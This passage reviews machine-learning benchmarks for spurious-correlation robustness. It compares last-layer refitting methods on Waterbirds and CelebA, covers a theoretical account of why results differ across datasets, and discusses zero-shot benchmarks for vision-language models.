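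In recent work, which method does better also depends on the benchmark. *SAGE* refits the last layer on generated validation images instead of images that people have sorted into groups. Refitting on the sorted images gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (89.7%, compared with at most 88.6%), but the generated images did better on CelebA (up to 82.6%, compared with 62.8%). Much of this reversal may come from a weak baseline, because the refit on sorted images used a single random subsample, whereas DFR normally averages over several and scores about 88% on CelebA.

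*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such differences. On coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the misleading signal is simple and changes a great deal between groups, which favours methods that use group labels. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so the conditions for success hold less well. How clearly a dataset separates methods can also depend on the amount of training data. In the paper's coloured MNIST experiment, ERM trailed a model trained on grey images by 13 points with 500 training examples and by 3 points with 2,000.

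Newer benchmarks increasingly test large pretrained models without first training them on the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) cautions that Waterbirds is poorly suited to this because its pasted images look unnatural, which alone may make a model fail. All the models it tested still did worse when the background was misleading. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes older benchmarks for narrow tasks whose groups and misleading features researchers know in advance. The best vision-language model it tested scored 37.9% on its own, broader benchmark. These tests can reveal spurious correlations that no one has annotated, but without a training set to divide into groups, they can't measure how much accuracy a method loses by inferring groups instead of using annotated ones.
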